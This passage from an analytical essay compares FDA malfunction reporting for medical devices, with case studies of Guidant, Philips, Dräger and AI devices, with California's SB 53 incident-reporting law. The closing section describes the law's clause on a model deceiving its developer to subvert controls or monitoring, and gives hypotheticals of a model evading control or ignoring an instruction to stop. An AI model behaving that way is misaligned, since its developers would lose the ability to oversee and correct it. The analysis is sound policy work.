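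Even a complete system of this kind would find mostly injuries. Health records and insurance claims contain diagnoses, treatments and bills, and a pump that stops for a minute without hurting anyone produces none of these. If a record of the stoppage exists, it is probably in the pump's memory or a technician's notes. Becton Dickinson had 2 million such service records and went back through them only after an inspection.

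## Did malfunctions give warning? Three devices

Reports of harmless failures are supposed to reveal a hazard before it hurts anyone. Guidant, Philips and Dräger each knew of failures in a device before they warned the public. Guidant's implanted defibrillators could short-circuit, foam inside Philips breathing machines crumbled, and Dräger's breathing hoses for infants cracked. The table lists two Guidant product lines separately because their histories differ.

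| Device | First known failure | First report to the FDA | First known serious harm | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidant Prizm 2 | February 2002 | By February 2005 at the latest | By March 2005 (a death) | May 2005 |
| Guidant Renewal 1 and 2 | By early 2004 | Date unclear | July 2004 (a death) | June 2005 |
| Philips breathing machines | About 2010 | 2011 | Disputed | June 2021 |
| Dräger infant hoses | By August 2026 | Unclear | None reported by September 3, 2026 | September 2026 |

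### A short circuit in Guidant's defibrillators

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart from inside the chest and delivers a shock if it detects a rhythm that could kill. In Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, the wire that carried the shock ran past a metal tube with the opposite charge. The wire's insulation could degrade, and workers who positioned the wire by hand sometimes left it too close to the tube, according to *In re* (2007), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in a patient's lawsuit. The current could then jump to the tube instead of reaching the heart, and the short circuit could disable the device. Doctors had no test to predict which devices would fail.

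Guidant received its first report of such a failure in February 2002. A Prizm 2 had given a woman three unneeded shocks while she was dancing, and she had it removed and sent to the company. The failure wasn't quite harmless, since she needed surgery, but it came about three years before the first death that Guidant linked to the flaw.

The company used that time to fix new devices, and its engineers needed only a handful of failures to find the flaw. It knew of at least three failures by May 2002, and it changed the manufacturing process that April and again in November. By December 2005 it had received no reports of this failure among about 18,000 devices built after the second change. That figure comes from *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), a review by outside experts that Guidant commissioned.

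But Guidant didn't retrieve the older devices or tell doctors about them. Surgeons implanted about 4,000 more, including roughly 1,300 that the company shipped from its stock after it started making the improved version.

Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a dangerously enlarged heart, had received a Prizm 2 as a teenager. He died on March 14, 2005, during a bike trip in Utah, after the device short-circuited. His doctors in Minnesota had 47 other patients with the same model. One of the doctors, Barry Maron, asked Guidant officials that May how they would publicize the problem. Maron recalled in HealthDay's *Heart Device Maker Stayed Silent on Defects, Critics Claim* (2005) that they said they didn't need to and that it wasn't advisable. His team then contacted the patients itself.

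Guidant first told physicians about the flaw in a letter dated May 23, the same week *The New York Times* published an article about it (Medical Device Daily, 2005). The government later alleged that Guidant disclosed the problem only after a *Times* reporter contacted it. On June 17, Guidant recalled about 29,000 defibrillators at the FDA's urging (Meier, 2005, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*). By then the company had counted 28 failures among some 26,000 Prizm 2 devices built before the first manufacturing change.

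### What the FDA had been told

The malfunction rule had worked in one respect, because Guidant had reported to the FDA that short circuits had caused failures. Oukrop's doctors found the reports when they searched the agency's public database after the death. Even so, Maron told HealthDay that the database "really provides no useful information."

The two facts are compatible. Oukrop's doctors knew which model and fault to look for. Before the death, somebody would have had to pick out a few short circuits from the tens of thousands of reports that arrived each year and recognize that they had a common cause.

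The FDA also had a better source than the individual reports, because makers of defibrillators and pacemakers had to file annual reports that broke down failures by cause. *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) describes the one that Guidant submitted in February 2005. A table on page 60 of a 96-page section listed 10 Prizm 2 devices that had failed from an "electrical short" in the year to May 31, 2004. Earlier annual reports had used the term "electrical overstress" instead, so a reader comparing the reports could have missed the pattern.

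Guidant took eight months after the end of that year to file, compared with three months in each of the previous three years. If it had filed after three months again, the FDA would have had the table about six months before Oukrop died. As it was, the FDA could have followed its policy of reviewing such reports within 90 days without anyone reading the table before his death.

Doctors couldn't see the table because the FDA treated annual reports as confidential. Guidant instead gave them an overall "survival" rate, which for the Prizm 2 was 98.14 percent after three and a half years. That rate combined sudden failures with batteries that had run down. Daniel Schultz, who then headed the FDA's device center, said that sorting hundreds of filings into public and confidential parts would take too many resources. Robert Hauser, another of Oukrop's doctors, believed that releasing the data might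 have saved Oukrop's life.

Guidant's procedures gave little weight to rare but deadly failures. Its engineers usually began a formal trend analysis after four similar events in 12 months, though they could start after one if they had safety concerns. The company told doctors about a fault when a device performed worse than predicted or when the company had advice that could improve patients' outcomes. A model could therefore meet its reliability target even if a few units failed in a way that could kill a patient. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that, without the *Times* article, Guidant's criteria would not have led to a letter to doctors or a recall.

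The panel advised Guidant to refer even a single event to independent reviewers if it carried a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to happen in other patients. The panel considered recommending a minimum number of failures that would trigger a warning, but decided against it. Its advice resembles the FDA's presumption of recurrence, but requires some evidence that the fault is systematic. The advice also concerns what to tell doctors, which the malfunction rule does not specify.

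### When a warning can cause harm

Guidant defended its silence by saying it had concluded that surgery to replace a defibrillator was riskier than leaving the device in place. Anne Curtis, president of the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional group, told HealthDay that if surgery carried a 0.5 percent risk of infection and the device had a 0.1 percent risk of failure, a patient might be better off keeping the device and seeing a doctor regularly.

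Her second number was close to the real one. By December 2005 Guidant had confirmed 32 failures among the older Prizm 2 devices, or 0.12 percent. But an infection and a failed defibrillator aren't equally dangerous, and the risk also depends on the patient. A young person with a high chance of needing a shock has more reason to replace the device than an older patient who has never needed one.

Many patients chose surgery once they knew. In a survey of 37 doctors about five recalls by Guidant and its competitor Medtronic, the average share of devices removed ranged from 24 to 39 percent. Leopoldo Duron, the patient in the 2007 ruling, had a Prizm 2 that had never failed to deliver a shock he needed, but he was so afraid of dying before his operation that he drafted his own obituary.

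None of this justified implanting the old devices after the improved version was available. A patient who hadn't yet had surgery could have received a corrected defibrillator at no extra risk. A failure rate of 0.12 percent implies about five short circuits among the 4,000 older devices implanted after the fix, and probably more as they aged.

Advice based on a few early failures can also be wrong. On the day of the main recall, Guidant warned doctors that a memory fault could make certain other defibrillators lock up. It had confirmed two cases in about 21,000 devices, and it recommended changing a setting. The new setting made the fault more likely in some devices. By January 2006 the company had confirmed 33 failures, none of which killed a patient, and 30 of them were related to the setting it had recommended.

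### The separate duty to report corrections

The short circuit also affected Guidant's Contak Renewal 1 and 2, which combined a defibrillator with a pacemaker. With these devices, the company had much less time between the first failures and the first death.

When a Renewal detected a possible problem, it beeped so that the patient would see a doctor. A test could then bring up a yellow screen with an instruction to check the leads, the wires between the device and the heart. The screen did not indicate that the device itself might be faulty. In 2004 a doctor in Spain saw this screen, found nothing wrong with the leads and sent the patient home. About a week later the patient developed heart trouble, the Renewal failed to respond, and he died. Guidant admitted in *U.S. v. Guidant, LLC* (2010), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, that this was the fourth short circuit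 it knew of in a Renewal.

Guidant stopped shipping Renewals that August. Surgeons kept implanting hundreds that had already left the factory, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. In March 2005, when it knew of 12 short circuits, the company sent doctors a "product update" on how to respond to the yellow screen. The update did not mention the flaw or the death in Spain.

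This update became the basis for one of two criminal charges. Under US law, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days, even if it has already reported the failures that led to the correction. New instructions for doctors can count as a correction. Guidant admitted that its update was a correction and that it hadn't told the FDA in time.

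The other charge concerned the Prizm 2. In its August 2003 annual report, Guidant described the second manufacturing change, an insulating sleeve meant to prevent short circuits, as minor and as having no effect on the device's performance. Guidant admitted that this description was false and misleading.

Neither charge was for failing to report malfunctions. Guidant told the court that it had informed the FDA of the Renewal failures in separate documents. Myerburg and colleagues had earlier written that the company reported its defects as the regulations required. A company can apparently file its malfunction reports and still mislead the regulator about what they mean.

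A malfunction report might tell the FDA that one defibrillator had short-circuited. If Guidant had also honestly explained why it added an insulating sleeve, the FDA would have learned that the company considered the problem serious enough to change the design, and that thousands of devices without the sleeve were still in use. Anyone with both the report and the explanation would have needed far less skill to see the danger. An AI developer that retrains or restricts a model because of misbehavior has the same kind of information, and a duty to report only the misbehavior might not cover it.

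Guidant pleaded guilty in April 2010. Judge Donovan Frank found that the two offenses themselves had not directly harmed anyone, since the update reached doctors and the false statement described a change that made the device safer. But he rejected the plea agreement, partly because it included no probation. In January 2011 he sentenced the company to three years of probation and more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture. Its parent company, Boston Scientific, later paid $30 million to settle civil allegations that Guidant had knowingly sold defective devices for Medicare patients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boston Scientific and Subsidiaries to Pay $30 Million for Guidant's Sale*.

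By the end of 2005 Guidant had associated seven deaths with the short circuits, two in patients with a Prizm 2 and five in patients with a Renewal.

### Foam in Philips breathing machines

Philips made ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnea by blowing air through a mask to keep the sleeper's airway open. Many of these devices contained polyurethane foam to muffle noise. The foam could break down, and users might then inhale or swallow particles of it or breathe in chemicals it released. On June 14, 2021, Philips recalled millions of the devices.

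Complaints had begun about a decade earlier. In 2023 ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported that Philips had withheld more than 3,700 of them from the FDA over 11 years. By the FDA's count, between 2011 and April 2021 Philips filed only 30 reports that the company linked to foam breakdown. None involved an injury or a death, so they were the kind of early warning the malfunction rule is meant to produce, but they averaged only about three a year for machines that millions of people used every night.

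FDA inspectors visited the company after the recall and found internal assessments and tests of the foam dating back to 2016. A search of complaints since 2008 for words such as "foam," "particles" and "black" returned more than 222,000. Many were probably unrelated to the foam, since "black" could describe almost any part of a machine.

Philips replied that it had evaluated the complaints case by case. The malfunction rule allows a company to do this and to decide against reporting, because the company judges whether harm is "likely." That discretion matters a great deal when harm is slow to appear. An engineer can work out what happens to a patient within minutes of a pump stopping, but it takes a toxicologist to assess the effect of breathing in foam particles for years, and the first complaint about black specks in a tube gives little evidence of it. A company that waits for evidence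 of illness before reporting is in practice applying a harm trigger.

The recall prompted many more reports. By the end of September 2023, the FDA had received more than 116,000 that mentioned actual or suspected foam breakdown, including 561 reports of deaths. These reports can't establish how many people the foam hurt, because sleep apnea patients often have other serious illnesses, and a widely publicized recall leads people to report deaths and cancers they would not otherwise have connected with the machine. Philips also reviewed old complaints after the recall.

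Philips said that most of the reports alleged malfunctions without serious injury, and that its later tests showed the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA considered the tests inadequate. Nobody can therefore say whether the early complaints came before the first injury, if there was one.

In 2024 Philips agreed to a court order that restricted its US sales of new sleep apnea machines until it met a list of requirements. It also agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury claims, without admitting fault.

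### Cracks in Dräger's infant hoses

The VentStar Resus Neo, made by the German company Dräger, is a disposable hose that carries breathing gas to infants weighing up to 22 pounds, often in emergencies. Dräger's *Important safety notice!* (2026), a letter dated August, warned customers that the hose could crack and leak. Users had noticed obvious cracks in hoses before using them. If a cracked hose leaked or fell off during treatment, a baby could get too little oxygen and die.

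The FDA published an early alert, a notice it issues about potentially high-risk problems before it finishes assessing them. Dräger had reported no serious injuries or deaths as of August 27. The FDA's *Breathing Circuit Recall* dates the alert to September 3 and reports no serious injuries or deaths as of that day. On October 2 the agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

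This is the sequence that supporters of harmless-failure reporting hope for. People noticed a defect, the manufacturer heard about it, and hospitals received a warning while no serious injury was known. But the FDA's notice gives no reason to credit the malfunction rule. It attributes the alert to Dräger's letter to its customers, and the letter to the cracks that users had found, and it mentions no malfunction reports. Dräger may have filed some, but the FDA could also have learned of the problem through the duty to report corrections and removals.

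According to FDA records, Dräger similarly recalled another of its products, a connector between a breathing system and a patient's tube or mask, after multiple complaints of cracked hoses. Complaints to a manufacturer can lead to a recall without anyone at the FDA finding a pattern in the agency's database.

The Dräger hoses were also an easy case. A nurse can see a crack and throw the hose away, but nobody could see the flaw in a Prizm 2, and replacing one required surgery. Dräger lost some stock by warning hospitals about the hoses but put no patient at risk, and companies have much less reason to hesitate over a warning like that.

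Injuries may have occurred even though none were reported. An infant who needs a breathing circuit in an emergency is already very ill, so the staff might attribute a sudden drop in oxygen to the illness and never inspect the hose.

### How often do reports come before injuries?

Three cases can't show how often malfunction reports give useful warning, especially since two of them are famous because something went wrong. According to an early GAO audit, the FDA linked 25 percent of its classified recalls from 1985 to 1995 to event reports of some kind. In another early GAO audit, almost half of the most serious recalls had no associated report.

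Neither figure shows whether reports of harmless failures came before the injuries. A recall linked to 50 reports might have followed 49 harmless failures and one death, with the FDA acting only after the death.

Between June 17 and September 22, 2005, Guidant issued safety advisories about seven faults, including the Prizm 2 short circuit, which it had already written to doctors about in May. Myerburg and colleagues listed what the company knew when it issued each advisory, which makes a small comparison possible.

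| Fault | Failures counted in the advisory | Patient harm known by then |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit, Prizm 2 | 28 of about 26,000 devices | One death |
| Short circuit, Renewal 1 and 2 | 15 of about 16,000 | One death |
| Memory fault, certain defibrillators | 2 of about 21,000 | None beyond replacement of the device |
| Sticking magnetic switch, Renewal 3 and 4 | 4 of about 46,000 | None |
| Leaking seal, older pacemakers | 52 confirmed of 78,000 | Not given |
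| Timing component, newer pacemakers | 36 of 49,500 | Fainting and slow heartbeats |
| Second timing fault, newer pacemakers | 16 of 341,000 | None |

In three of the seven cases, Guidant warned doctors before the fault had caused any known harm beyond an operation to replace the device. The best example is the switch, which could stick and stop a defibrillator from delivering a shock. Four failures among 46,000 devices led to a recall. A doctor could remove the danger without surgery by reprogramming the device, which took about five minutes.

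In the decade before 2005, Guidant's heart-device business issued between one and three safety advisories a year. It then issued six in just over three months, including one that covered both timing faults. The press, the FDA and Congress were all watching by then, which probably led the company to act on failures that it would previously have kept under internal review. Its products are unlikely to have become so much worse in a single summer.

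This suggests that the same number of harmless failures can lead to a recall or to nothing, depending on who is paying attention. The evidence comes from one company during a scandal, so it can't supply a general rate. A better estimate would start with a random sample of recalls and establish for each one when the manufacturer first learned of the fault, when it first reported a malfunction, and when the first patient was hurt. MAUDE could supply some of the reporting dates, but often only the company's own files show when it first knew. Much of Guidant's history became public through lawsuits, a criminal investigation and the panel's access to company records.

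Researchers would also have to count the reports of malfunctions that never led to serious injury. An analyst in 2003 would have read the few early reports of short circuits alongside thousands of others about faults that never seriously hurt anyone, so the warning would have been less obvious than it seems after a recall.

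## Medical devices that use AI

Guidant's engineers needed only a handful of failed defibrillators to find the short circuit. Failures are harder to recognize in a device that uses machine learning, a form of AI in which software learns patterns from example data instead of following a programmer's rules. The FDA authorized the first such devices, which screened for cervical cancer, in 1995. Its list of AI devices had grown to at least 1,357 by February 2026, when Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Most of these devices analyze medical images.

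### Wrong answers that look normal

A nurse can see when an infusion pump has stopped, but when software wrongly marks a scan as clear, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient. Doctors may find the missed tumor only months later, after it has grown, and by then nobody may think to check what the software did.

A correct output can also mislead. Five people reported that a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitor checks for irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks, which don't always disturb the rhythm. One of the five put off going to the hospital because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed all five cases to user error.

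*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can become less accurate even if nobody changes the software. In covariate shift, the model is used on patients unlike those it was trained on, such as older or thinner ones. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes. For example, one model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, issued more than twice as many alerts in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients were hospitalized, because it could not reliably distinguish the two illnesses. No part breaks in either case, so a user has no obvious event to complain about.

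### When is a missed tumor a malfunction?

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumors on chest scans and is specified to miss 5 percent of them. A hospital then discovers a tumor that the software missed. Under the MDR definition, this is a malfunction only if the software failed to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. But the software can miss 5 of every 100 tumors and still meet this specification, and this tumor may be one of those five.

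The presumption of recurrence doesn't help, because it applies only after a malfunction, and everyone already agrees that the software will miss more tumors.

If a radiologist spots a tumor that the AI missed, the patient is unharmed and the company can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. A nurse who catches a stopped pump prevents harm in much the same way, but the FDA expects a report about the pump because it clearly malfunctioned. If the radiologist also misses the tumor and the delay seriously harms the patient, the company may have to report the injury even if the AI didn't malfunction. So for errors within the specified rate, MDR can in effect require a report only when there is harm.

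A single miss can still reveal a malfunction, for example if the software analyzed the wrong patient's scan or if the labeling promises that it finds every tumor above a certain size. Otherwise the evidence has to come from many patients.

Suppose the software misses 2 percent of large tumors and 14 percent of small ones. Three-quarters of the tumors in the company's test were large, but only a third are large in a screening program that catches cancers early. The overall miss rates are then:

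- company's test: (3/4 × 2%) + (1/4 × 14%) = 5%
- screening program: (1/3 × 2%) + (2/3 × 14%) = 10%

The miss rate has doubled from 5 to 10 percent with no change to the software. A hospital in the program that sees 40 tumors a year should expect four misses instead of two. But software that met its specification would still miss four or more out of 40 about 14 percent of the time, so the hospital couldn't conclude much from its own figures. Ten such hospitals together would see 400 tumors a year and should expect about 40 misses instead of 20. If the true rate were still 5 percent, the chance of 40 or more misses would be below one in 10,000.

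To discover this, somebody would have to pool the hospitals' results and count the tumors the software found and the tumors it missed. They would need an independent way to find the missed ones, such as biopsies, later scans, or radiologists who read the scans without seeing the software's marks. A database of malfunction reports doesn't include the number of tumors the software found, because the reports cover only failures.

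Even with this evidence, the company might dispute that the software had malfunctioned. If the labeling listed a 5 percent miss rate for all patients, the software did not meet that specification. If the labeling listed that rate only for a mix of tumors like the one in the test, the company could argue that the software was performing as specified.

The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. The company's product literature warns that the AI can misclassify real abnormalities, so a missed rhythm wouldn't necessarily be a malfunction. Medtronic told Reuters that its review found only one missed event among the 16, and that some of the others involved the display of data, not the AI. The reports show that individual misses sometimes reach the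 FDA even when it is doubtful that the rule requires reporting them.

A company that finds a malfunction must still judge whether a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. It may count on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, but faulty AI can mislead them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them from following bad advice.

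### What 266 reports described

Researchers who study health information technology examined 266 MAUDE reports about devices that used machine learning, received between January 2015 and October 2021. They read the written accounts and classified what had happened in each case:

| Consequence | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Hazard that could cause harm in other circumstances | 66% |
| Actual harm | 16% |
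| Near miss, in which somebody intervened to prevent harm | 4% |
| Other, including disrupted care, failures without consequences, and complaints | 14% |

Seventy percent of the reports described a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, which is the kind of event the malfunction rule is meant to capture. But most of the dangers had little to do with machine learning. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and many described mechanical trouble, such as an arm that moved without a command or a scan that stopped halfway. Problems with getting data into the device contributed to 82 percent of the events. The researchers traced only 25 events, about 9 percent, mainly to an algorithm error.

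Problems with the device itself made up 93 percent of the events, and 13 percent of them harmed a patient. Problems with how people used the device made up the other 7 percent, but 56 percent of them caused harm, about four times the rate for device problems.

The researchers concluded that safety work should pay more attention to how people use these devices. That is sensible, but the reporting rule probably accounts for part of the difference. Manufacturers usually don't have to report user errors that hurt nobody, so MAUDE leaves out many harmless mistakes. The comparison also includes only 18 use problems.

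In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Handley and colleagues examined whether such reports contain enough information to identify AI as a cause. They reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 (25.2 percent) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5 percent) had too little information for the reviewers to tell, even though they were specifically looking for AI problems.

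Reuters searched a larger set, 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, labeled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. It did not allege that a patient was harmed, and Samsung Medison, which owns the device, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. The 115 reports are about 8 percent of the total, but the true share could be much higher because a user who gets a wrong result may not know that software produced it.

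Researchers have trouble assembling a complete set of reports on devices that use AI. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026), most regulators' databases don't label devices as using AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices by hand, but its threshold for including a device is unclear. Ong's team tried using software to sort the text of adverse event reports, but the results weren't accurate enough, so the researchers had to screen reports themselves.

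### Two products, most of the reports

Babic and colleagues set out to assess how well the FDA monitors the roughly 950 AI devices it had authorized by August 2024. Their final dataset covered 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers classified 91 percent of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI.

Two product codes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. One, with 319 reports, was for a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microorganisms. Most of the complaints were that it had named the wrong microorganism, often because of gaps in its reference library. The other, with 275, was for DarioHealth's blood sugar monitor, which users said gave incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

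The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, had two reports. Both described a failure to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but a repeat could kill someone. The malfunction rule is meant to catch failures like these, and ranking devices by number of reports would have put the platform near the bottom.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and none gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32 percent of reports, compared with 22 percent for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 percent, compared with 13 percent. In 610 of the 943 reports, it was unclear whether the reporter was a health professional. These gaps matter more for a machine-learning model than for a pump, because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

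Some of the classifications were doubtful too. The only two reports classified as deaths both concerned the Dario monitor, and neither family member who called the company connected the death with the device. In another case, a HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart arteries came back negative, but the patient later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the false result to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. Babic and colleagues see this as over-reporting. I'm not convinced, because MDR covers serious injuries that result from user error as well as from malfunctions.

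Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises health care companies, drew a more reassuring conclusion from similar data. It found nearly 600 reports about AI devices in the five years to early 2024, more than half of them about inaccurate results. The firm saw no early signs of broad, systemic problems and no reason to review AI devices more strictly than others. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found adverse event reports for only 5.2 percent of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other devices cleared by the same route.

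A low number of reports would suggest that a model is safe if users could easily recognize its wrong answers. If they usually can't, an unsafe model could also generate very few reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of triage software that doctors find unhelpful and start to ignore. The doctors have no reason to complain to the manufacturer, so the FDA never hears about the problem.

Recalls provide a partial check on whether malfunctions are reported. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. It found no matching report in MAUDE for 29 of the 43, about two-thirds, and for 22 it found no safety notice from a European regulator either. The study matched records by the names of manufacturers and devices, so it probably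 missed some, and some of the recalls may have started with a company's own tests.

### TruDi before and after AI

Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System to see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. By then TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters.

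The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology.

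Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

The annual rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight reports in about three years to 100 in about four. That increase justifies an investigation, but it can't establish that the AI was responsible. MAUDE doesn't record how many operations used TruDi, so wider use could explain the increase. Duplicate reports and publicity from the lawsuits may also have added to the count.

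Other parts of the software changed as well. In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using certain curettes, which are scraping instruments, with one version of TruDi until they installed an update. The screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place, which could lead a surgeon to damage the skull base or cause a leak of the fluid around the brain. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a software design change and does not mention AI. A surgeon misled by this fault would probably have described it much like a fault in the AI.

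Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chose. Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments, which a different part of the system may handle. To find out whether the AI contributed to the injuries, investigators would need the software version and logs from each operation, including whether the AI features were in use. They would also need the number of operations with and without those features to compare injury rates.

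### Reporting a rate instead of an event

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers of AI devices send the FDA regular updates in addition to reports of individual events. Each quarter, a company would disclose any significant change to the model's training data or to the conditions in which people use the model. The company would also check whether the model gives similar answers for similar patients and how well it performs for different demographic groups. The FDA would recommend performance measures after consulting industry.

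The FDA dropped a similar monthly requirement from its 1991 draft, expecting to do the analysis itself. It can't do that for the tumor software from reports alone, because it would also need to know how many tumors the software found, which the manufacturer or the hospitals would have to tell it. But the manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, so a duty that covered only changes the manufacturer knew about would miss some of the most important ones.

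They also suggest an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would improve the classifications but could take far longer than the 30-day deadline allows, so it might work better after the first report.

A regulator could also look for errors directly instead of waiting for complaints. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 clinics in Kenya where staff used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent). In 67 of those cases, the recommendation entered the final record. The other 48 were mostly near misses that nobody has a reason to report. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the researchers attributed to the AI, so a count of bad recommendations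 is a poor guide to how many patients get hurt.

The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to adapt its adverse event reporting to AI, but industry groups argued that the agency should rely on its existing tools, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

Any of these changes would require FDA staff who can judge whether a shift in a model's error rate is real. By early 2025, the agency had a unit of about 40 AI scientists, some of whom tested whether devices' performance got worse over time. Former and current employees told Reuters that about 15 of them then lost their jobs or chose to leave during the government's staff cuts. The Department of Health and Human Services says it is trying to expand the agency's capacity in this area.

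## California's reporting duty for deceptive AI behavior

The FDA's rules cover AI only when it is part of a medical device, so they don't apply to the general-purpose models behind most chatbots and coding agents. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. Most of these incidents are reportable only if they hurt someone. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer, which can be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

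### Who must report, and what

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones face a penalty if they don't.

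A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its outputs) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception, and if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

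A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

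The first three items on the list are harm triggers. The last, which I'll call the deception clause, is a harmless-failure trigger.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which describes the law on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

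The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, which limits how much harm it can prevent. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is about to cut the power to a hospital. If the model hasn't hurt anyone yet and hasn't deceived the developer, this isn't a critical safety incident, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone.

The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Beginning in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train models this large, so a summary that hides their identities may have to leave out most of what happened.

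Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue.

### The deception clause and the FDA rule

| | FDA malfunction rule | SB 53 deception clause |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A device doesn't meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this |
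| How dangerous it must be | Likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again | Demonstrates a materially increased risk of a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) |
| Who judges first | The manufacturer, which needs a qualified person to decide against reporting on medical grounds | The developer, with no required qualifications |
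| Deadline | 30 calendar days after any employee learns of it, or five work days for some urgent dangers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent |
| Record of a decision not to report | A file that explains the decision, open to FDA inspectors | None |
| Who sees the report | The FDA and, after redaction, the public | State officials, and any federal officials they inform |

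California's deadline is shorter than the FDA's, but its definition of failure is much narrower. A model that openly ignores an instruction to stop has failed to perform as intended, but it hasn't deceived anyone. It is also harder to establish that a model deceived someone than that a pump stopped. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on what an AI agent intended.

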